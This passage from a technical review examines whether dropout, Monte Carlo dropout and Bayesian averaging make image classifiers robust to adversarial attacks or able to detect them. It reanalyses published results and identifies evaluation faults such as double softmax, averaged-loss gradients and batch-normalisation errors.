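They also measured each network's local Lipschitzness, which describes how fast its outputs can change near an image. If a perturbation of size s changes each output by at most L · s, it can narrow the gap between two classes by at most 2L · s. An image with gap g therefore keeps its label under every perturbation smaller than g / (2L). In practice, they averaged the following quantity over the n test images:

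(1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖xᵢ − x′‖∞

The maximum is over all inputs x′ within the budget, and a ten-step search similar to PGD estimates it. A lower value means a smoother network but not necessarily a more robust one, because halving all of a network's outputs would halve the value without changing any labels.

Each table cell gives the result without dropout, then the result with it. The attack is ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031. The dropout rate is 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

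| SVHN | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Local Lipschitzness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.85% → 96.66% | 2.66% → 1.52% | 149.82 → 152.38 |
| Adversarial training | 91.68% → 93.05% | 54.17% → 57.90% | 16.51 → 11.68 |
| RST (λ = 2) | 92.39% → 95.19% | 51.39% → 55.22% | 23.17 → 17.59 |
| TRADES (β = 3) | 91.85% → 94.10% | 54.37% → 62.41% | 10.15 → 4.99 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 91.83% → 93.46% | 58.12% → 63.24% | 5.20 → 3.30 |

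| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Local Lipschitzness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.81% → 93.87% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 425.71 → 384.48 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% | 26.23 → 31.59 |
| RST (λ = 2) | 83.87% → 85.49% | 41.75% → 40.24% | 23.80 → 34.45 |
| TRADES (β = 3) | 85.55% → 86.43% | 46.63% → 49.01% | 22.42 → 14.69 |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 84.46% → 84.69% | 48.58% → 52.32% | 13.05 → 8.13 |

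On SVHN, dropout improved all three measures for every robust method. Robust accuracy rose by about four percentage points for adversarial training and RST, and by five to eight for TRADES. Clean accuracy also rose, although making a classifier more robust usually lowers it.

On CIFAR-10, only TRADES benefited from dropout. For adversarial training and RST, dropout improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced robust accuracy and made the networks less smooth. Yang and colleagues write that dropout lowers the local Lipschitz constant for all methods, but their table contradicts this. They do not explain why TRADES gains more than the others.

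The gains don't seem to come from a weak attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with a stronger one, which targets each wrong class in turn with 20 steps per class. Dropout still raised the accuracy of TRADES (β = 6) from 52.82% to 58.53% on SVHN and from 46.05% to 49.72% on CIFAR-10. It also still slightly lowered accuracy for adversarial training and RST on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack lowered the accuracy of the TRADES networks by about the same number of points with or without dropout, so there is no sign that dropout was masking the gradient.

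Dropout also narrowed the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, for every robust method. For RST on CIFAR-10, the gap on attacked images shrank from 43.5 to 33.1 points, but only because accuracy fell more on attacked training images (from about 85% to 73%) than on attacked test images (by 1.5 points). A narrower gap is useful only if test accuracy also rises, as it did for TRADES.

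The experiment has two weaknesses. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less, such as the decrease for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, may be due to chance. The networks without dropout also had no weight decay, and on CIFAR-10 they classified about 99% or more of the clean training images correctly, so dropout had a lot of overfitting to correct. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work in which early stopping reduced this kind of overfitting and the other remedies tested did not help. They do not compare dropout with early stopping, which might have produced some of the same gain.

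The best CIFAR-10 result with dropout was 49.72% under the stronger attack, far below the 73.71% that Bartoldson's network reached under AutoAttack after training on 300 million synthetic images. If dropout helps mainly by reducing overfitting, it should help less with that much training data. This is consistent with Blanchet and colleagues' recommendation to use lower dropout rates for larger datasets.

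## Dropout left on at prediction time

Dropout is normally turned off at prediction time, so an attacker faces a fixed network. Engineers who leave it on hope that a network that changes from one pass to the next will be harder to attack. They also hope that averaging over many passes will make it behave like a Bayesian neural network, which some researchers believed to be naturally robust. Both hopes have held up poorly against attackers who average over the randomness.

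Leaving dropout on may make a classifier harder to attack because the network draws a new random mask (a pattern of active and inactive units) for each pass. A layer of 200 units has 2²⁰⁰ possible masks, or about 10⁶⁰. Even an attacker who knows every weight can't know which units will be active when the network processes the altered image.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The designer chooses an initial distribution, the prior, before seeing any data, and training shifts probability towards weights that fit the examples. The network's prediction is an average over the resulting distribution, the posterior. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size. *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2026) credits Gal and Ghahramani with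 showing in 2016 that dropout can approximate it. Each mask acts as one draw of the weights, and Monte Carlo dropout averages the output probabilities over many masks. If the sub-networks are vulnerable to different perturbations, the average may remain correct when a perturbation causes one of them to misclassify an input.

### Defensive dropout as a game

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence on unpredictability. They describe a game in which the defender chooses the dropout rate at prediction time. The attacker knows the network, the layer that uses dropout and the rate, but not the mask. The defender proceeds as follows:

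1. Train the network at the dropout rate that gives the best clean accuracy.
2. Keep those weights and raise the prediction-time rate in steps from zero.
3. At each step, attack the network, then record the attack's success rate and the clean accuracy.
4. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by as much as the defender will tolerate.

The stopping rule does not depend on the attack's success rate, so in practice the defender uses the highest dropout rate that keeps accuracy on clean inputs acceptable.

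Dropout acted on a single layer near the output, and the four convolutional layers before it stayed deterministic. The main attack was Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, aimed at a chosen wrong label. It took 100 gradient steps for each setting of its constant, using randomly sampled sub-networks to compute the gradients. On MNIST, with a training rate of 0.3, its success fell sharply:

| Dropout rate at prediction | Success of Carlini and Wagner's attack |
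|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24.66% |
| 0.3 | 24.00% |
| 0.5 | 13.89% |

A dropout rate of 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.7 reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 43.33%, with clean accuracy at 77%. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence that keeps a random selection of units and favours the most active ones, reduced the success rate only to 77.78% at similar accuracy.

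On MNIST, dropping a tenth of the units in one layer cuts the attack's success by three-quarters, but tripling the dropout rate reduces it almost no further. This is probably because the attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It stops just past the boundary for the sub-networks it sampled, and a slightly different mask puts the image back on the correct side. An attacker can avoid this by pushing the image further past the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner did when they transferred images to distilled networks. Wang and colleagues report no results with a larger margin.

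The success rate also counts only attacks that produce the chosen wrong label. If the attacker wants a 3 and the network outputs an 8, the attack counts as a failure, although the output may still be wrong. A success rate of 13.89% therefore doesn't imply a robust accuracy of 86%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the protection to noisy gradients. They sampled 50 gradients for one CIFAR-10 image at each of several dropout rates and found that the values varied more at higher rates. This variation hinders an attacker who uses one sample at a time, but averaging gradients over n independent masks reduces it by a factor of √n, so an attacker can overcome it with more computation.

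### Attacking the average prediction

The attacker doesn't need to guess the mask. A classifier that averages many passes gives nearly the same output each time, and that output has a gradient like any other. At every PGD step the attacker draws n masks, averages the probabilities they produce, and climbs the loss of that average:

δ ← proj(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L( (1/n) Σₖ p(x + δ; maskₖ), y )))

The order of the operations matters. In an invented example, a classifier has two classes and two equally likely dropout masks, A and B. It averages the correct class's probability over the two masks and predicts the right label if the average is above 50%. The attacker can choose among three perturbations.

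| Perturbation | Correct class, mask A | Correct class, mask B | Average | Label | Loss under A alone | Average of the two losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% | right | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| First | 10% | 95% | 52.5% | right | 2.30 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Second | 99% | 2% | 50.5% | right | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| Third | 45% | 45% | 45% | wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

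An attacker who considers only mask A picks the first perturbation, which gives the largest loss under that mask, but the attack fails because the prediction under mask B stays correct. An attacker who computes a loss for each mask and averages the losses picks the second, which also fails. Only an attacker who averages the predictions before computing the loss picks the third, which changes the label. With two classes, the loss of the average prediction exceeds 0.69 (the negative logarithm of one half) exactly when the label is wrong. The average of the losses has no such threshold, because a confidently wrong prediction under one mask can make it arbitrarily large.

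Feng and colleagues note that averaging the gradients of separate losses is the weaker attack whenever the loss is convex, as the cross-entropy is. The two gradients are

average of the losses: −(1/n) Σₖ ∇pₖ / pₖ

loss of the average: −Σₖ ∇pₖ / Σₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of the correct class under mask k. In the upper formula each mask's response is divided by its own probability, so the masks that the attack has already fooled count most. At the second perturbation, mask B would count about 50 times as much as mask A, and the attack would keep working on B, where it has almost nothing left to gain. The lower formula gives every mask the same weight.

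Defensive dropout predicts from a single random pass, so an attacker wants a perturbation that fools the network under as many dropout masks as possible. The average probability across masks is a smooth approximation of the share of masks under which the attack succeeds. The tests of defensive dropout sampled a new sub-network at every attack step. This also averages out some of the noise over 100 steps, but it averages the gradients of separate losses instead of using the gradient of one loss on the average probability.

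### The claim that Bayesian averaging cancels gradients

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued that a Bayesian average leaves the attacker with no gradient. Their argument starts from the observation that realistic images fill only a thin surface, called a manifold, in the space of all possible images. An MNIST image, for example, has 784 pixels, but random settings of those pixels almost never look like a digit.

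Imagine an extremely wide network, fully trained on unlimited data. Its loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, so moving along the manifold changes nothing, and any remaining gradient must point off it at a right angle. The data say nothing about how the network should behave off the manifold. For any network with gradient v at a given image, Carbone and colleagues show that another network fits the data equally well and has gradient −v there. A prior that favours neither gives both the same posterior probability, and they conclude that the gradients cancel:

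average over the posterior of ∇ₓL(x, w) = 0

Each network in the average, with weights w, may be easy to attack on its own, but the average gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow.

Showing that every network has an opposite doesn't quite prove that the average is zero, because the opposites might together have a smaller share of the posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, from the same team, describe the earlier result about the average as a conjecture. They then prove it under these assumptions:

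- the network is infinitely wide
- the weights have independent normal priors
- the average runs over the true posterior, not an approximation
- realistic inputs fill a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, not a curved surface

An infinitely wide network of this kind is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose average prediction depends on how similar a new input x is to each training input xᵢ. The similarity depends on the products x · xᵢ and x · x. Take a direction v of length one at a right angle to the subspace, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for every training input and v · x = 0. After a step of size t along v,

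(x + tv) · xᵢ = x · xᵢ

(x + tv) · (x + tv) = x · x + t²

One product doesn't change and the other changes only with t², so the slope at t = 0 is zero. The proof needs a flat subspace because on a curved surface no single v is perpendicular to every training input. Bortolussi and colleagues also expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces, since distant training inputs often have little influence.

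One test of the idea used a small regression problem whose inputs all lie on a line in a plane. With 512 hidden units, the slope at right angles to the line averaged 0.013 for a Bayesian network and 0.123 for an ordinary one. Widening the network from 16 to 512 units reduced this slope about fourfold for the Bayesian network and 3.5-fold for the ordinary one, so ordinary training also benefits from width.

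A clean image with zero gradient can still have adversarial images nearby, because the t² term can grow within the perturbation budget. PGD usually starts from a random point, which lies off the manifold, where the theorem doesn't apply. If harmful perturbations do exist, the theorem describes a form of gradient masking.

The theorem offers even less support for dropout. Monte Carlo dropout averages over masked copies of one trained set of weights, and the proof does not show that their gradients come in opposing pairs. Carbone and colleagues expect some simpler kinds of randomness to fail. For example, training networks on random resamples of the data makes them differ along the manifold but not off it.

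### Testing the Bayesian claim with corrected attacks

Carbone and colleagues tested finite networks on 500 MNIST images with a perturbation budget of 0.1. They sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that researchers consider the most accurate way to approximate a posterior. Their PGD attack took 15 steps and averaged the gradients of 250 sampled networks.

| Perturbation within the budget | Accuracy |
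|---|---|
| PGD | 97.0% |
| FGSM | 96.0% |
| Random change of +0.1 or −0.1 to each pixel | 85.0% |

The random changes did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign of vanishing gradients, which is probably right. But the random changes also prove that harmful perturbations exist within the budget, so robust accuracy is at most 85%. The 97% figure is slightly above even the network's accuracy of about 95% on clean test images.

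Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three faults in the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of separate losses and applied the softmax twice. The logits were also so large that numerical overflow left many images with a gradient of zero, much as in the distilled networks.

The double softmax is an easy mistake because standard attack software takes logits as input and applies the softmax itself, whereas a Bayesian network outputs an average of probabilities. Suppose a ten-class network assigns a probability of 1 to the correct digit and 0 to the other nine. A second softmax turns the 1 into e / (e + 9), or 23%, and each 0 into 8.5%. The attack then uses a loss that barely distinguishes a certain prediction from an uncertain one.

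Feng and colleagues found this fault in the code of every earlier study they re-examined, and say it weakens attacks. It was probably the least harmful of the three faults here, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and for a confident network the second softmax changes the gradient's size much more than its direction. With two classes, it doesn't change the direction at all.

They corrected the faults by dividing the logits by 100 while computing the attack and then testing the altered images on the original network. Accuracy under PGD was 2.2%, compared with the published 97.0%. For networks trained with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, accuracy was 0.07%, compared with the published 93.8%.

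The faults don't account for the whole difference, because the new test was also harsher. It used a budget of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST, and 40 steps of PGD. The comparison is fairer for another Bayesian method, by Wicker and colleagues, because both tests used a budget of 0.1 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The original code, which also applied the softmax twice and averaged gradients, gave 40% robust accuracy. Feng and colleagues put the corrected figure at around 6%.

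Bortolussi and colleagues ran new tests on MNIST with a different network and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Under PGD, accuracy was 86.4% for the Bayesian version and 33.4% for the ordinary one. But the Bayesian version was less accurate on clean images, at 91.4% compared with 98.4%. The attack still averaged gradients, this time over 50 samples.

They also used ZOO, a black-box attack, and again found the Bayesian networks more robust. This is weaker evidence against gradient masking than it seems, because ZOO estimates the gradient by querying the network with slightly different inputs. If the true gradient is close to zero, the estimate will be too. Square Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, would be a better check.

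Feng and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on their own networks and found no marked advantage for the Bayesian ones. Robust accuracy at these budgets varied widely with the random seed and the training settings, so a single Bayesian network beating a single ordinary one is weak evidence that Bayesian networks are more robust. Running the corrected attack on the networks from the 2022 tests, at the same budget of 0.1, would settle the disagreement.

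The most direct evidence on dropout comes from networks that Feng and colleagues trained themselves. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 after every activation function and averaged 100 forward passes for each prediction. The attacker used 40 steps of PGD on the loss of the average prediction, with only ten dropout masks per step.

| Data and network | Budget | Accuracy under PGD, Monte Carlo dropout | Accuracy under PGD, ordinary network |
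|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four-layer network | 0.3 | 0.52% | 1.10% |
| FashionMNIST, four-layer network | 0.1 | 5.37% | 8.02% |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 4.40% | 4.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 4.23% | 4.74% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The dropout networks scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones in all four comparisons. Feng and colleagues expect that a better-tuned attack could bring every score close to zero. In the same tests, the networks' uncertainty did not reveal which images had been attacked.

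This test only approximates defensive dropout, which used rates of up to 0.7 and made each prediction from a single pass. A higher rate makes the gradient noisier, so an attacker would need more masks per step. But ten masks were enough against networks with dropout in every layer, so dropout in one layer probably wouldn't stop an attack.

Feng and colleagues call the theory correct but dispute the experiments. These positions are compatible because the theorem is about infinitely wide networks and the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is too slow for larger networks, so the ones they trained with it had only about 100,000 weights. They leave open how larger networks would behave.

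Other randomised defences have had similar problems. Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their code attacked only one randomly chosen network at a time. It also used a PGD step thousands of times larger than the budget, which pushes any pixel with a nonzero gradient to its limit at every step. Correcting these faults lowered accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.16 from 11.4% to 4.2%. Adv-BNN combines a Bayesian network with adversarial training. In 2019, Zimmermann found that its robustness fell considerably when the attacker averaged gradients. Feng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training alone may explain whatever robustness remains.

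Testing with dropout on can also change how batch normalisation behaves, because many programs use a single switch to put both into training or prediction mode. Batch normalisation rescales the activations, and in training mode it does so using the other images in the batch, so the answer for one image depends on which images the tester runs alongside it. Feng and colleagues advise testers to leave dropout on but keep the normalisation layers fixed.

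### Costs and benefits without an attacker

Monte Carlo dropout was meant to give more accurate confidence estimates, not to stop attacks, and on clean images it does this modestly well. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) compared it with several other methods in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*. The method closest to an ordinary network is DDU, which adds an uncertainty score to a trained network without randomness. MiniImageNet contains everyday photographs, BloodMNIST contains images of blood cells, and PathMNIST contains images of tissue samples.

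| Data | Accuracy, Monte Carlo dropout | Accuracy, DDU | ECE, Monte Carlo dropout | ECE, DDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.54% | 94.12% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| MiniImageNet | 64.70% | 65.83% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| BloodMNIST | 98.42% | 98.52% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| PathMNIST | 94.14% | 94.53% | 3.4% | 4.1% |

Dropout improved calibration on three of the four datasets and slightly reduced accuracy on all four. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The method averaged five passes, which takes about five times as much computation per prediction. An ensemble of five separately trained networks needs the same computation per prediction and did better on CIFAR-10, with 94.94% accuracy and an ECE of 0.9%, but it takes five times as much training.

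Dropout's behaviour under random noise depends on the network and the amount of noise. Feng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half of their test images and discarded the network's least certain predictions. On CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation 8/255, average accuracy over a range of thresholds was 99.35%, almost the same as the 99.37% on clean images. On MNIST, with noise of standard deviation 0.3, a ResNet-18 with Monte Carlo dropout had an average cross-entropy of 2.34 on the remaining predictions, slightly worse than the 2.30 from giving every digit a probability of 10%. Two other Bayesian methods scored 1.09 and 0.59 with the same architecture, while a four-layer network with dropout scored close to zero.

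For language models, leaving dropout on can cost far more accuracy. Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned 19 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with about 4 million to 355 million weights. The task was to decide whether an answer to a factual question, or a continuation of an everyday scene, was correct, so guessing would score 50%. At a typical dropout rate of 0.1, ten of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off. These were the largest losses:

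| Model | Dropout off | Dropout on |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, already trained to answer questions | 73.5% | 49.7% |
| ALBERT | 64.0% | 48.9% |
| DeBERTa, base size | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| ELECTRA | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| SpanBERT | 74.5% | 70.1% |

The five models not in the table lost no more than 4.4 points on a test of only 200 items, although Caiado and Hahsler call the loss severe for all ten models. Their scoring also puts Monte Carlo dropout at a disadvantage, because they scored each of 100 passes separately and averaged the accuracies. Monte Carlo dropout normally averages the probabilities from all passes and then chooses a label. This would correct some errors if different passes make different ones, but it could do little for a model that is wrong on the same items in most passes.

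Raising the dropout rate to 0.6 lowered accuracy by 27 points on the factual questions but by only one point on the everyday scenes. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that recalling facts depends on stable internal representations, which dropout disrupts. A simpler explanation is that accuracy on the scenes had little room to fall, since even at a rate of 0.1, four of the five best models scored between 46% and 54%, about as well as guessing.

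## Uncertainty scores as a detector of attacked inputs

An attack that changes the label does less harm if the user sees high uncertainty and knows not to trust the answer. Monte Carlo dropout does not keep labels correct under attack. Its uncertainty scores, which researchers hoped would reveal attacks, have mostly detected weak ones by people who were not trying to avoid detection. PGD usually makes a dropout network more certain than it is about clean images, even when the attack targets only the label.

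### Why an attacked input might look unfamiliar

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, start from the idea that adversarial images lie off the manifold of realistic images, where the network's answers are extrapolations. A detector could flag attacked images directly by measuring their distance from the manifold, but distance in pixel values is a poor guide to visual similarity, and modelling the probability of whole images is difficult. Smith and Gal therefore use uncertainty as a substitute for this distance. Networks that fit the training examples equally well should disagree with one another far from the data, and dropout can sample such networks with little computation.

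Three quantities describe the uncertainty of T dropout passes. The probability of class c on pass t is pₜ(c), and its average over all passes is p̄(c).

predictive entropy = −Σ_c p̄(c) · log p̄(c)

expected entropy = (1/T) Σₜ [ −Σ_c pₜ(c) · log pₜ(c) ]

mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Predictive entropy is the uncertainty of the averaged answer. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual passes, and mutual information is the part of predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between the passes. The table gives three invented cases with two classes and four passes, using natural logarithms.

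| Probability of "cat" on each pass | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, every pass splits the probability between the two animals in the same way. More training data would not help, because the picture is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty). In the second row, each pass assigns a high probability to one animal, but the passes differ on which one. This suggests that the network has not learned to classify such pictures (epistemic uncertainty). Predictive entropy is the same in both rows, so only mutual information distinguishes them.

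Smith and Gal compared predictive entropy and mutual information on blended pairs of handwritten digits. Averaging two digits pixel by pixel gives an unnatural double exposure, while blending them inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information rose clearly only for the double exposures. A detector based on predictive entropy would therefore raise false alarms on digits that are merely badly written.

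The third row of the table could be a successful attack on a picture of a cat. Every pass is confident and wrong, and both measures are close to zero. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy cannot be negative. An attack that makes the average answer confident therefore also lowers the mutual information, without having to target it.

### Claims of detection and their refutations

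Feinman and colleagues proposed an early detector of this kind in 2017, using the variance of the probabilities across dropout passes. This is close to using mutual information, because Smith and Gal show that the variance, summed over the classes, is the first term of a series for the mutual information. In the second row of the table, the summed variance is 0.48 and the mutual information is 0.64.

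Carlini and Wagner examined the detector and other detection methods later in 2017. Feng and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner broke the detector, while Smith and Gal call it a partial exception to the general failure of these methods. Both descriptions could be fair if dropout made the attack harder without stopping it.

Smith and Gal then moved from handwritten digits to photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on a large image collection, added dropout before a new final layer, and averaged the results of 20 passes. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The noisy images were a sensible control because a detector should not mistake ordinary noise for an attack.

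The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher uncertainty than a random unattacked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BIM is the multi-step form of FGSM, and MIM is a version of BIM in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. All three attacks could change each pixel by up to 10/255.

| Attack | AUC, predictive entropy | AUC, mutual information | Labels changed, dropout off | Labels changed, dropout on |
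|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.48 | 0.53 | 48.7% | 54.7% |
| BIM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| MIM | 0.05 | 0.66 | 76.3% | 90.7% |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones, but in their own results all three attacks changed more labels with dropout on, both at this budget and at half of it.

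Feng and colleagues found three faults in the published code:

- The batch normalisation layers were in training mode. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through the network in separate groups, so the detector could pick up statistics of the group instead of properties of the image.
- The code for the noisy images clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, although the values ran up to 255. This erased most of each picture and left the noisy images looking nearly identical, with very low mutual information.
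- The attack applied the softmax twice, which weakened it.

The clipping error alone could explain much of the result. If half of the unattacked images were noisy and always had lower mutual information than the attacked images, a detector that separated clean images from attacked ones no better than chance would still have an AUC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This is slightly above the best figure in the table.

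With the faults corrected, the detector did no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues then tried a stronger attack. It first caused misclassifications with dropout off, then used 40 steps to lower the uncertainty with dropout on. This attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

### Why attacks on the label lower the uncertainty

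Feng and colleagues also tested detection on their own networks. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain ones, and measured accuracy on the rest. Average selective accuracy is the mean of these accuracies over discarded shares from 0% to 99%.

Suppose half the images are attacked, and the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. Discarding images at random keeps accuracy at 50%. A perfect detector discards all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images are gone. Accuracy falls to zero at the same point if the detector is the worst possible and discards all the clean images first. The best and worst possible scores are about 85% and 15%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which treats the rise and fall in accuracy as straight lines when both are curved. For example, after a perfect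 detector has discarded a quarter of the images, two-thirds of the rest are correct, not three-quarters.

The last column of the next table is for an attack designed to evade the detector, which uses predictive entropy as its uncertainty score. The attack tries to change the predicted label for 40 steps and to lower the uncertainty for another 40, while staying within the original perturbation budget. HMC stands for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but more accurate way to sample a Bayesian neural network.

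| Data and method | FGSM | PGD on the label | PGD on the label, then on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| FashionMNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |

The detector looks useful against FGSM, though its scores in that column are inflated. On CIFAR-10 the dropout network still classified 26% of the FGSM images correctly, so discarding images at random would have scored about 60%. Under PGD the dropout scores are far below 50%, so the detector mostly discarded clean images and kept attacked ones. Attacking the uncertainty as well made little further difference.

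With two classes, predictive entropy is highest at the decision boundary, where each class has a probability of 50%. An attack raises the entropy as it pushes an input towards the boundary and lowers it again on the other side. When the probability of the correct class has fallen to 40%, the label is already wrong, but the entropy is still 0.67 nats. FGSM takes a single step and often stops in this uncertain region. PGD keeps taking steps that increase the loss, and once the probability of the correct class reaches 1%, the entropy is only 0.06 nats. Testing a detector only on FGSM therefore tests it on the attack that is easiest for it to catch.

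In Smith and Gal's experiment, flagging images with unusually low predictive entropy would have detected BIM with an AUC of 0.93, if the figures from that code can be trusted. But an attacker can choose when to stop, and an image with a wrong label and an ordinary level of confidence would pass both this test and one that flags high entropy.

HMC did better than dropout. On MNIST it stayed above 50% even when the attacker knew about the detector, but on FashionMNIST it fell below 50%. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which is too harsh for HMC's MNIST result. That result gives some support to Smith and Gal's view that dropout's crude approximation of a Bayesian network is part of the problem.

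The fall in uncertainty also occurs without dropout. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, found it in CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog". They attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, using PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack. All three attacks lowered accuracy and predictive entropy on most datasets. Under AutoAttack, average accuracy fell from 64.5% to 0.5%. The attacks targeted only the labels, so an attacker could lower the uncertainty without knowing that anyone was monitoring it.

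Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by retraining CLIP on attacked images. They treated its outputs as a Dirichlet distribution, as evidential networks do, and penalised any difference between the distributions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 30.6%, and uncertainty became a better guide to errors. Most of the gain came from the adversarial training, which reached 28.7% without the penalty. The penalty had a larger effect on clean accuracy, raising it from 43.8% to 54.2%. These attacks also targeted the label, so the improved uncertainty scores are untested against attacks designed to lower them.

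### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Uncertainty is also commonly used to flag inputs of a kind the network has never seen. Feng and colleagues tested this by mixing CIFAR-10 images with an equal number of house-number photographs. The network has no class for house numbers, so any label it gives them is wrong and it should decline to classify them.

Without an attack, Monte Carlo dropout had an average selective accuracy of 77.5%, close to the best possible score. Feng and colleagues then altered only the house numbers, using PGD to lower the network's uncertainty about them. The score fell to 15.3%, close to the lowest possible, because the network rejected real images of trucks and cats and confidently labelled house numbers as trucks or cats. With FGSM, the score fell only to 75.3%.

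HMC was again more resistant but not safe. In a similar test with handwritten digits as the familiar images and clothing as the unfamiliar ones, its score fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, while dropout's fell from 83.9% to 20.0%. Kopetzki and colleagues had found the same weakness in Dirichlet models, so it does not depend on one way of computing uncertainty.

### Whether dropout's spread measures missing data

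All these detectors rely on the assumption that dropout passes disagree more where training data are scarce. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this assumption without adversarial inputs. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy training points with a gap in the middle, and compared dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with sampled weights.

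Both comparison methods became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of the dropout passes stayed roughly constant everywhere. The same happened in a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data. The dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its spread was no wider there than outside.

A short calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that dropout acts on the last hidden layer, at a rate δ. If hidden unit j has the output hⱼ, and the weight wⱼ connects it to the final score, then across the dropout passes

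variance of the score = δ / (1 − δ) · Σⱼ wⱼ² hⱼ²

The variance under dropout depends on how much each unit contributes to the score, and its formula doesn't include the number of training examples nearby. Contributions might be larger in unfamiliar regions, but this isn't guaranteed. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, the uncertainty depends directly on the distance to the training examples.

Smith and Gal had seen a related fault in a network for handwritten digits. They used an autoencoder to draw a two-dimensional map of possible images and computed the dropout uncertainty at each point. The map had "holes" where the images were meaningless scribbles but the network was confident in its classification, in one case as a 2. An attacker could search for such holes.

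Both teams found that training several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooling their passes partly solves the problem. Separately trained networks disagree most where data are scarce. Pooling removed some of the holes in Smith and Gal's map and widened the spread in the gap studied by Djupskås and colleagues. It also multiplies the computation needed for training, and neither team tested whether it helps against an attack on the uncertainty score.

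The curve-fitting tests used small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units for one-dimensional data and 124 for two-dimensional data, and the networks predicted numbers instead of classes. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method altogether. But their result means that users should check dropout's uncertainty on data with known gaps before relying on it.

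### Favourable reports from landmines and laser scanners

Despite these results, two papers from 2025 recommend Monte Carlo dropout for detecting attacks. In both papers, the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

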